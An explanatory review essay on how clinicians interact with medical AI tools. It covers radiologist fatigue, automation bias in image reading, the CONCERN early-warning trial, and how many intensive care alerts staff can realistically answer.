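The idea that attention fades during repetitive searching goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Psychologists call this a *vigilance decrement*. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a large English trial, explains that in double reading, both readers normally go through a batch of 30 to 50 women's mammograms in the same order. If the decrement affects breast screening, both would be least alert for the same women. The trial had the second reader go through the batch in reverse, so that at least one reader would be fresh for each woman.

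Reversing the order had no effect. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, then used the trial's data to look directly for a vigilance decrement. Using records for 1,069,566 women and 360 readers, they measured how performance varied with the number of women a reader had assessed since last taking a break of at least 20 minutes.

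| Position since the last break | Share of women the reader wanted to recall | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

As readers worked longer without a break, they got faster and recalled fewer healthy women, with no statistically significant change in the number of cancers they found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that a programme screening two million women a year would have 28,400 more false alarms at the higher recall rate than at the lower one. They conclude that screening services should let readers work uninterrupted for as long as they choose.

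The trial's design makes these results more convincing than most observational findings. In the group with reversed batches, the two readers saw the same women in opposite orders, yet both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went, so differences between the women can't explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared in sessions of every length, so it does not come from fast readers choosing longer sessions.

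A small decline in cancer detection is still possible. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008) for every five additional women since the last break. If that effect compounds evenly, the odds fall by about 4% over 100 women, with a plausible range of an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which correct recalls fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the two results may not be very different.

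In both countries, the main change over a session seems to be that readers become more reluctant to recall women, rather than less able to see cancer. A reader late in a long session might therefore dismiss more of the AI software's flags, including some correct ones. No one has tested this in either programme.

The English result is reassuring about long sessions, but not about heavy workloads in general, because the readers chose their own pace and breaks. A radiologist with a growing queue of emergency scans can choose neither, and has to switch between very different kinds of scan. It is quite possible that both findings are right, and that experts can read for a long time at their own pace but make more mistakes when too much work arrives.

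### Accepting a wrong answer

*Automation bias* means accepting an AI output that the clinician would have rejected after an independent check. It can lead a radiologist to report a disease that the AI flagged but the patient doesn't have, or to miss a disease that the AI didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a very large effect. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

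| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right, so their c in the formula was below one half. But the experiment used no real AI system, and the researchers chose how many errors to include and where to put them. Radiologists who use a product for years may learn which of its suggestions to distrust.

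Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a commercial program that looks for aneurysms on MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists in Munich read 20 scans twice, once with the program and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had a false alarm. Three readers at each level of experience rated the ten false alarms, which gives 30 ratings per group:

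| Readers | Rated "certainly not present" (without AI → with AI) | Follow-up MRI scans recommended (without AI → with AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees with 6 to 12 months in neuroradiology | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 |

Only the trainees' results changed by a statistically significant amount. They found all the aneurysms with the AI and 69% without it, and their average reading time fell from 228 to 164 seconds. The other two groups also got faster, but the two radiologists in Lausanne, who used a different program, took longer with it. Kim and colleagues had their readers look at the AI marks first, which may have shortened the search.

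The experiment exaggerates how often such errors would happen in practice, because half of its scans had false alarms, a much higher share than readers would normally see. The readers had also seen five correct AI results beforehand, which the researchers included partly to build trust. The study focused on false alarms, so it is a poor guide to what happens when AI misses an aneurysm. Misses may be the greater danger, because many of the readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss.

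Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, so not all deference to AI comes from misplaced trust. More time to check would not remove that legal pressure. Deference also creates more work, since the trainees' 12 additional MRI recommendations would have meant 12 more scans for someone to read.

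### Adding time pressure

In theory, people under time pressure rely more on AI because they have less attention for an independent judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 microscope images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. They did half of the images in each round under a time limit.

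The AI made the experts more accurate overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger because experts under pressure moved further towards the AI's estimate.

One common way to measure this kind of movement is the *weight of advice*:

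**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)**

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 10 / 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means copying it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors who moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

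Experiments outside medicine are broadly consistent with this. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, volunteers decided whether two photographs showed the same person, helped by a simulated face recognition system. They followed the system most when they had the least time, but did not accept significantly more of its errors. The system made few errors, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. Even with the system's help, the volunteers were less accurate than the system alone, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

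Time pressure was more harmful in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure, mostly because people missed more target objects. Automated help lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%.

Relying more on AI under pressure can be sensible. If a rushed radiologist would be wrong on 10% of scans and the AI on 5%, following the AI reduces total errors. But the radiologist then corrects fewer of the AI's errors and provides less of a second opinion, so a department can have good average accuracy with very little oversight.

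None of these three experiments involved intensive care staff or radiologists with a full worklist. The pathologists' time limit is the closest available substitute for a busy day. The result suggests that workload makes people rely more on AI, but it doesn't show how many more errors would get through.

### Five years of lung-clot scans

The best evidence on how radiologists treat AI results over time comes from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study of a large US health system. Eight hospitals and clinics introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers had 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, read by 389 radiologists. For each scan taken after the software was introduced, they compared the AI's result with the radiologist's diagnosis.

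Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year but only 12% by the second year, and the rate then roughly levelled off.

The fall has at least two plausible explanations. Radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, in which case accepting more of them was good judgement. Or they may have checked the flags less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. They add that hospitals may encourage agreement, since a radiologist who overrules a correct flag could face a lawsuit.

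Some details suggest learning, or at least show that radiologists kept thinking for themselves. They diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged in 1.6% of scans, which is about 15% of all the clots they diagnosed while using the software. The radiologists who disagreed most with the AI's flags also became more independent again later. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth.

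Other details are less reassuring. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. The software could show a preview of the image on which it had found a clot, but the median radiologist pointed the cursor at it for only 32% of flags. This does not prove carelessness, because radiologists can check a flag on the scan itself without using the preview.

Follow-up scans could show who was right, but very few patients had one. Among patients rescanned within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected a flag, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan in 31%. The percentages suggest that this group had only about 26 patients, and some may have developed a clot after the first scan. A better test would be to have experts re-read a random sample of accepted flags from each year without seeing the AI's result. If radiologists had accepted a growing share of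 the wrong flags, that would be over-reliance.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues provide only limited evidence about workload. They found rejection rates of 18.5% by day, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, but these differences could be due to chance. Rates were similar on weekends and weekdays. Radiologists who had read many of these scans accepted flags about as often as those who had read few. None of these comparisons measures how busy a radiologist was when reading a particular scan.

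Lung-clot scans per radiologist rose from an average of 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while death rates among the scanned patients stayed roughly the same. The researchers suggest that the AI may have improved productivity without harming patients. But ten scans a month is about one every two working days. These radiologists presumably spent most of their time on other scans, which the researchers did not count, so the figures are almost no help in estimating how many AI results a person can check in a day. Staffing changes may also explain part of the increase. The total number of scans grew by only 16%, and fewer radiologists shared the work (187 in the AI period, compared with 309 in the longer period before it).

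Unchanged mortality is weak evidence that clinicians kept checking carefully. About nine in ten of these patients had no clot, and many were ill with something else, so a modest increase in wrong diagnoses would hardly change how many died.

The study's timing data can't settle the question either, because the average of about 3.6 hours runs from the doctor's order to the diagnosis. A radiologist could halve the minutes spent on each scan without changing that average much. In more precise records, the AI's alert usually came after the radiologist had opened the scan, so in most cases the software gave a second opinion during the read rather than triaging scans. This may be why patients with clots did not get faster diagnoses.

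### Mental effort and burnout

AI can also make work more or less tiring without changing how long it takes. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 participants. Most of the studies asked people to rate things like mental demand, time pressure and effort on NASA's Task Load Index questionnaire or a variant of it.

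The good news is mostly about note-taking tools, which listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note. Thirteen of the studies tested these. In one randomised trial of 238 doctors, those with either of two such tools reported a lower task load than those without. In another study, 40 clinicians worked both with and without a tool, in random order, and their average workload score fell from 221 to 118. (That is a 47% reduction, though a table in the review gives it as 61%.)

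Across three before-and-after studies, the odds of burnout also fell by about half after clinicians started using note-taking tools (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). However, Gong and colleagues predict an odds ratio between 0.06 and 3.82 for a new hospital, a range that includes a large increase. Most of the users were volunteers who adopted the tools early, and few studies followed them for more than three months.

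For AI that helps interpret images, Gong and colleagues found only three studies and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. In one, at a German hospital, AI for prostate MRI made no significant difference to radiologists' workload scores, while the average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Another, of radiology trainees, reported a lower workload but gave no figures, and the third had only 12 participants.

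Programs that advise on treatment or warn of danger had mixed effects on workload. Two decision aids reduced mental workload in simulated emergencies. But when a children's emergency department introduced an AI program that warns of sepsis, its staff's average workload score rose from 43 to 57. None of the 21 studies took place in an adult intensive care unit.

Surveys of burnout among radiologists who use AI have had conflicting results. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) found only two that used an established questionnaire, both from China. In the larger survey, of 6,726 radiologists, 40.9% of AI users had burnout, compared with 38.6% of non-users. Burnout was more common among those who used AI more, and combining AI with a high workload carried an additional risk. In the other survey, radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout.

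Neither survey can show what caused the difference. Overstretched hospitals may be more likely to buy AI, and burned-out radiologists may leave before they become long-term users. A gap of 2.3 percentage points is also small compared with a burnout rate of around 40% in both groups.

In *Cognitive Load*, Ghodasara, a neuroradiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, describes how AI tools can both add to and ease the mental strain of the job. One night on call, a program flagged a scan for a blocked brain artery without showing where the blockage was. Ghodasara spent five extra minutes searching, found nothing, and kept worrying about it after moving on to other scans. But a tool that drafts the conclusions of reports leaves Ghodasara less drained at the end of the day, even if it saves no time.

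The difference makes sense because a drafting tool takes over part of a job the doctor already had to do, while an unexplained flag gives the doctor a new question to answer. But a clinician still has to check the draft, and none of the 21 studies used a validated measure of the effort of checking. A lower workload score could mean that checking is easier or that clinicians are doing less of it.

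## Intensive care alerts and the staff who must answer them

Warnings in intensive care interrupt other work, unlike scans on a worklist, and a warning that a patient's blood pressure may be about to collapse can't wait long. A nurse who gets one while giving drugs or turning a patient has to stop that work or leave the warning unanswered. How much AI output critical care staff can check therefore depends on how many interruptions they can handle while still looking after their patients.

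Most trials of AI warnings took place on general wards, where patients who get worse may need to move to intensive care. Their results are the closest available guide to what would happen in an intensive care unit, but only a rough one.

### One warning, step by step

Suppose an intensive care patient is developing sepsis. A typical warning would go through five steps:

1. **Data.** Monitors send the patient's heart rate and blood pressure to the computer system. The bedside nurse adds observations, such as how alert the patient is, and the laboratory adds blood results.
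2. **Score.** The program calculates the patient's risk. No person is involved.
3. **Alert.** If the score is above a set threshold, the program notifies staff.
4. **Assessment.** The bedside nurse checks the patient and makes sure that the readings are real and not due to a loose sensor. If the nurse is worried, a doctor examines the patient and reads the chart.
5. **Treatment.** The doctor orders tests, fluids or antibiotics. The nurse takes the blood and gives the drugs.

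A single alert can interrupt several people. In SCREEN, a sepsis trial on 45 hospital wards, each alert goes to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse (who leads the shift) and the patient's medical team. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* that the bedside nurse and a physician must both acknowledge it on the computer. Even a false alert therefore takes up two people's attention.

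In a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, nurses used the program's risk information to monitor patients and to decide who would care for them, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

### Counting the alerts

The number of alerts follows from the same quantities that determine how often a flag on a scan is right:

**alerts = assessments × [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]**

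An assessment here is one calculation of one patient's score. Prevalence is the share of assessments at which the patient really is deteriorating.

In a hypothetical 24-bed unit, the program scores every patient once an hour for a 12-hour shift. Prevalence is 2%, sensitivity 80% and specificity 95%.

- Assessments: 24 × 12 = 288
- Correct alerts: 288 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 4.6
- False alerts: 288 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 14.1
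- All alerts: 18.7, of which 25% are correct

If each alert takes 10 minutes to check, the shift's alerts take 187 minutes. How heavy a workload that is depends on who checks them. The table uses the UK minimum of one non-consultant doctor or advanced practitioner for every eight patients, and assumes that every patient is sick enough to need their own nurse.

| Who answers | Alerts per person | Time per person | Share of a 12-hour shift |
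|---|---|---|---|
| The shift leader alone | 18.7 | 187 min | 26% |
| Three doctors | 6.2 | 62 min | 9% |
| 24 bedside nurses | 0.8 | 8 min | 1% |

Bedside nurses usually can't order the treatment, so although each could probably find the eight minutes, they would still have to pass the correct alerts, and any they are unsure about, to the doctors. The ten-minute figure is also an assumption, as none of the trials below timed how long staff took to check an alert.

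Alerts also bunch together, which the averages don't show. If the program scores every patient on the hour and each patient's chance of an alert is independent, two or more alerts will arrive together in 47% of hours. Four or more will arrive together in about 7% of hours, or nearly once a shift. With three doctors on duty, at least one patient then has to wait, even though the doctors spend only 9% of their shift on alerts.

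More frequent scoring increases the workload. Scoring every 15 minutes at the same accuracy would produce 75 alerts and 12.5 hours of checking, which is more than one person's whole shift. Many of these alerts would be repeats about the same few patients, so the hospital could mute the program for a few hours after each alert, but a patient could get worse during that time without setting off a new one.

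In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days as workable for general wards. The invented unit produces about 156. Jang and colleagues count at most one alarm per patient per day, which lowers their figures, but even counted that way, a unit could stay under 10 only if at least nine in ten patients had no alarm on a given day. Intensive care patients are much sicker than ward patients, so that range may be impossible in intensive care.

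### When there are more alerts than staff can answer

If staff have time for only some of the alerts and answer them in no particular order, the share of deteriorating patients they reach is

**effective sensitivity = sensitivity × (alerts answered / all alerts)**

In the invented unit, staff who can spare 100 minutes will answer 10 of the 18.7 alerts. The program's sensitivity is still 80%, but its effective sensitivity is 0.80 × 10 / 18.7, or 43%.

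Staff can do much better by answering the highest scores first. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day* describes a model that uses the first six hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. Its results for two databases of past patients show what a limit on alerts would cost:

| | MIMIC-IV database | eICU database |
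|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged in order to find 90% of deaths | 37 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Deaths found if staff can review only 10 of 100 patients | 52% | 34% |
| Share of those 10 flags that are correct | 55% | 32% |

In the MIMIC-IV data, 26% of the 37 flagged patients died. Staff who picked 10 of the 37 at random would find two or three of those who died, on average. If they picked the 10 with the highest scores instead, they would find five or six for the same amount of work. They would still miss nearly half of the deaths, and in the eICU data they would miss about two-thirds.

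A more accurate model would find more of these patients in the same staff time. In the eICU data, APACHE IVa, an established severity score, had an 87% chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived, compared with 72% for the new model. The comparison isn't quite fair, since APACHE IVa uses 24 hours of data instead of six. Waiting for the APACHE IVa score also leaves staff less time to act.

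Another way to limit alerts is to raise the threshold. Jang and colleagues tried this with records of 48,790 admissions to a South Korean hospital. Their program gives each ward patient a score from 0 to 100 to predict cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. They compared thresholds chosen by standard statistical methods with one chosen to keep alarms within the workable range.

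| Aim in choosing the threshold | Threshold | Sensitivity | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total of sensitivity and specificity (Youden's index) | 15 | 78% | 19.2 | 255 min |
| A workable number of alarms | 29 | 59% | 6.4 | 219 min |
| Best balance of sensitivity and alert precision (F1 score) | 60 | 19% | 0.7 | 147 min |

Raising the alarm threshold from 15 to 29 removes two-thirds of the alarms, but it also loses a quarter of the correct predictions and leaves staff about half an hour less to act. This seems reasonable if staff can't answer 19 alarms per 100 patient-days, because the extra predictions are useless if nobody follows them up.

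A better program eases the trade-off between sensitivity and the number of alarms. Jang and colleagues compared their program with NEWS, a standard score that nurses calculate from vital signs, when both were available. Their program had a sensitivity of 52% with 9.7 alarms per 100 patient-days, while NEWS had a sensitivity of 23% with 7.1. All these figures come from past records, so nobody had to answer the alarms, and the team did not test whether ward staff could cope with about ten per 100 patient-days. Some team members work for AITRICS, which makes the program.

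Even a correct alert that staff answer is useful only if it gives them new information. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models for improving palliative and end-of-life* describes a method that sets the alert threshold according to how many alerts the hospital has the resources to handle. It then counts only the benefit beyond what clinicians would have achieved without the model, since they sometimes act appropriately without an alert.

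In the invented unit, staff who answered 10 alerts at random would reach 43% of deteriorations. If they had already noticed half of these themselves, they would learn of only 21% from the program, even though its supplier could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 80%.

### The CONCERN trial

The most encouraging evidence on warnings comes from a large American trial of CONCERN, a program that did not interrupt anyone. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check more often and write more down than the rules require, but doctors may not notice. CONCERN detects these patterns in the nurses' records and puts a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record. The icon updates every hour, and every nurse, doctor and other prescriber on the patient's team can see it.

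Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, a preprint of the paper that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. They randomly assigned 74 units, including 21 intensive care units, in four hospitals to get the icons or continue as usual. The trial ran for a year in each of the two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022. The table shows the first serious event of each hospital stay. A hazard ratio below 1 means the event happened at a lower rate with CONCERN.

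| First event | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

NEJM Journal Watch reports one fewer death for every 250 patients, which is a very large effect for a coloured icon. Part of the difference may come from how Rossetti and colleagues counted outcomes. They recorded only each patient's first event, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and then died would count as a transfer, not a death. CONCERN increased transfers, so this method could have left some deaths uncounted.

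This probably can't explain the whole difference. At the usual-care rate, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths, 133 more than the 181 it had. The hazard ratio for transfers implies about 100 extra ones. Even if all of those patients had died, there would still be fewer deaths with CONCERN. A simple count of all deaths in each group would be more convincing.

Rossetti and colleagues also corrected their results. The preprint reported that patients went home about 9% sooner, based on average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, give the corrected difference as 4% but still say the trial found a lower risk of death.

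With CONCERN in use, about three more patients per 1,000 went to intensive care, and each needed a bed and a nurse there. Rossetti and colleagues argue that these transfers were timely and saved lives. If so, a successful warning system on the wards adds work for the intensive care unit, and a unit with no free beds could not deliver the full benefit.

Early warnings give staff more freedom about when to respond. According to Rossetti and colleagues, CONCERN can predict deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems. A doctor can deal with such a warning on the next ward round, whereas the alarms in Jang and colleagues' study came less than five hours before the event. CONCERN may therefore need fewer people on standby, though its trial did not measure how much time staff spent on it.

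CONCERN also depends on nurses having time to record their observations. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti says the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs". A nurse with too many patients may be very worried about one of them and still not record any extra observations. The warning could then fail on the busiest shifts, when other staff are also least likely to notice the problem. Patients did better with CONCERN even though hospitals were short of staff during the trial, so this is a possibility to check rather than a known flaw.

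### Other trials, and the sepsis alerts that came before

Across other randomised trials, warnings have shown no clear benefit. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 trials of monitoring technology outside intensive care. With alerts from predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those with standard care (95% range 0.61 to 2.31), a result compatible with either a large fall or a large rise in deaths. The odds of an unplanned transfer to intensive care were about the same as with standard care (0.95 times, 95% range 0.58 to 1.52). These estimates do not include CONCERN, which included both intensive care units and ordinary wards.

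Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in these comparisons as very low. The main analysis of deaths had only six trials and 13,716 observations across three kinds of technology. For alerts based on fixed rules, adding SCREEN moved the odds ratio for death from 0.91 to 0.86 and narrowed the range of uncertainty, but that range still included 1, which means no effect.

Clinicians' behaviour can bias a trial of this kind. In CoMET, a 2026 trial of an AI display, some beds had the display switched on and others did not. Yin and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias because clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to the beds with the display. The staff evidently did this because they thought the display was useful, but the transfers mean the trial can't show whether it was.

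Sending alerts to a specialist team does not guarantee a benefit. Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, studied 571 patients on eight wards of an American hospital. The alert program either notified a rapid response team, which helps ward patients who are getting worse, or kept its alerts hidden. When the team received the alerts, 17.8% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% when the alerts were hidden.

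*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean study, gives a rare figure for how often staff respond to alerts. It followed 35,627 ward admissions over a year. The model issued alerts in 2,906 of them, about eight a day. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4% of these admissions and took no extra action in the rest.

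Of the patients whose alerts led to a response, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of those whose alerts did not. This is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because staff decided which patients to respond to. Patients whose hearts stopped before anyone responded could also be counted in the no-response group, making a response look more protective than it was. Employees of VUNO, which makes the program, took part in the study.

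Park and colleagues emphasise that the hospital did not have to hire anyone, but it already had a response team of five intensivists and five nurses. The team worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, or 55 of the week's 168 hours, so no response team was there to review alerts for the other two-thirds of the week. Separate response rates for those hours would have shown how much staffing matters, but the study does not give them.

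In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied an AI warning program at Stanford, using data from 9,938 patients. Patients exposed to the program were 10.4 percentage points less likely to have at least one of three events: a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The study was not a randomised trial. Because staff decide when to call the team or transfer a patient, fewer calls could mean that fewer patients got worse, or that nurses and doctors handled more of the problems themselves.

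Earlier sepsis programs show how much results depend on alert precision and on who responds. The Epic Sepsis Model was already widely used in the United States when an independent test found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* contrasts this with TREWS, which monitored over 590,000 patients. When clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not.

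That comparison is not randomised either. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the comparison covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the program identified before they received antibiotics. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients with more obvious, more treatable infections. They may also have responded more slowly when they were busy, in which case some of the difference in deaths reflects staffing as well as the speed of one decision.

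The same review describes two randomised trials in emergency departments. In one, with 598 patients, the program alerted a pharmacist as well as the treating staff, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the other, in Thailand, the time fell from 50 to 46 minutes. The Thai department was already fast, so an alert could save little time. The time fell more in the trial that involved another trained person, but two trials in such different places can't show that the pharmacist was the reason.

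### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that staff respond more slowly, or stop responding, after too many alerts. Runs of false alerts could contribute to it. At the Epic model's precision of 12%, a nurse has about a 28% chance of answering ten alerts in a row without finding a correct one, if errors occur independently. At the invented unit's precision of 25%, the chance is about 6%.

The evidence that excessive alerts weaken staff response is mostly indirect. Gong and colleagues cite a usability study in which staff reported alert fatigue from using a program that predicts sepsis in children. Park and colleagues describe a hospital where automating NEWS brought no improvement in deaths or transfers to intensive care, which they attribute to excessive alerts. Neither finding shows how the response rate changes as the number of alerts rises.

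A low response rate is also hard to interpret. The Korean staff took no extra action for about half of the patients with alerts. They might have been tired of alerts or off duty, or they might have checked the patient's record and correctly decided that nothing more was needed. Only about 1.6% of the patients with alerts went on to have a cardiac arrest on the ward, so ignoring an alert was nearly always harmless in that respect, and staff may well have learned this from experience.

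Staff would still be wrong to ignore every alert. The study's percentages imply that about 46 of the 2,906 patients with alerts had cardiac arrests, as did about 23 of the other 32,721. If staff ignored every alert, they would therefore miss a warning for about two-thirds of the patients who had cardiac arrests.

CONCERN's silent icon avoids some of this problem because nobody has to stop work to dismiss it. But a busy doctor can overlook an icon more easily than an alert that requires acknowledgement. Yin and colleagues want future trials to report how many alerts staff receive, how long it takes someone to reach the bedside, and why staff don't respond. The most useful trial for planning would give similar units different alert thresholds and compare how often staff answer. Hospitals could then base their thresholds on how their own staff respond, rather than on a range from elsewhere.

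### Who is free to answer

A doctor with more patients receives more alerts and, because ordinary work also increases, has less time to answer them. In the invented unit, an intensivist with 8 patients would receive about 6 alerts in a shift and spend 62 minutes on them, while one with 12 patients would receive about 9 and spend 94 minutes. Both patient loads are within the UK's daytime guidelines.

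The study that found the lowest mortality at about 7.5 patients per intensivist did not cover AI alerts. In units that use them, the best ratio may be lower if answering alerts takes significant time, or higher if the alerts replace some of the chart searching doctors already do. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

Nurse staffing complicates any comparison between wards and intensive care. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* notes that ward nurses must divide their attention among several patients, which makes it harder to notice when one is getting worse. It cites a study of 49 unplanned transfers to intensive care, 46% of which were linked to insufficient monitoring by nurses. A program that monitors every ward patient could provide the missing monitoring.

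An intensive care nurse with one or two patients will often notice a problem before a program flags it, so alerts may add less new information than they do on a ward. They will probably also be more frequent, because so many intensive care patients have abnormal readings. A program that helps on a ward could therefore create more work and less benefit in intensive care. CONCERN included 21 intensive care units, but Rossetti and colleagues do not give separate results for them, so the trial can't show whether this happens.

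Staffing figures also overstate how many people can answer an alert. A nurse caring alone for a patient on a ventilator can't safely leave to check another patient's alert. The shift leader and any other nurse without an assigned patient can move between patients, but they also cover breaks and emergencies.

One response is to have someone outside the unit check the alerts first. Park and colleagues describe a large 2020 study by Escobar and colleagues in which remote nurses reviewed a program's alerts before ward staff heard about them. Deaths and admissions to intensive care fell. Park and colleagues note that such arrangements can require extra staff and new ways of working, which understaffed hospitals may not be able to provide.

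By a rough calculation, the main benefit of remote review is that it removes most of the interruptions from the bedside, while total staff time falls only slightly. Suppose a remote nurse spends five minutes on each of the invented unit's 18.7 alerts, passes on all the correct ones and dismisses 80% of the false ones. The unit then receives 7.4 alerts, 62% of them correct. Bedside checking falls from 187 minutes to 74, but the remote nurse spends 94 minutes, so the total is only 10% lower. A remote nurse could also cover several units, which would spread the alerts more evenly, as sharing a worklist does for radiologists.

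The calculation assumes that the remote nurse never dismisses a correct alert, which is optimistic because the nurse can't examine the patient. Escobar and colleagues' patients were also not yet in intensive care. Intensive care patients are sicker, many already have abnormal readings, and their treatment changes from hour to hour. None of the trials described here tested remote review of intensive care alerts.

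### Checking feeding tubes

In intensive care, AI can also check images that bedside staff need before they can act. Many patients there can't eat, so staff feed them through a thin tube that runs from the nose to the stomach. If the tube goes into the lungs instead, feeding can cause serious harm or death. An X-ray can show where the tube is, and several companies have developed software that detects misplaced tubes.

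*Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) examines how such software might fit into a British intensive care unit. It reports that up to 3% of these tubes end up in the airways, and that up to 40% of those cases lead to complications. With about a million tubes used in the UK each year, that could mean up to 30,000 misplaced tubes and 12,000 patients with complications.

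The alert formula also applies to feeding-tube X-rays, counting each X-ray as one assessment. If 3% of 1,000 X-rays show a misplaced tube and the software has 95% sensitivity and specificity, it will flag 77 of them, about 28 correctly and 49 wrongly. Someone has to recheck all 77 before feeding can start. The software will also miss one or two, so a clinician who trusts every clear result will eventually feed a patient through a misplaced tube.

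Checking a feeding tube on an X-ray is easier to schedule than answering a sepsis alert, because staff know when they have put in a tube and can look at the image when they are ready. But the patient may go without food or medicine until they do. At night, the doctor at the bedside with the X-ray could well be a junior one. Calling a radiologist or the consultant takes up senior doctors' time, and waiting until morning delays feeding.

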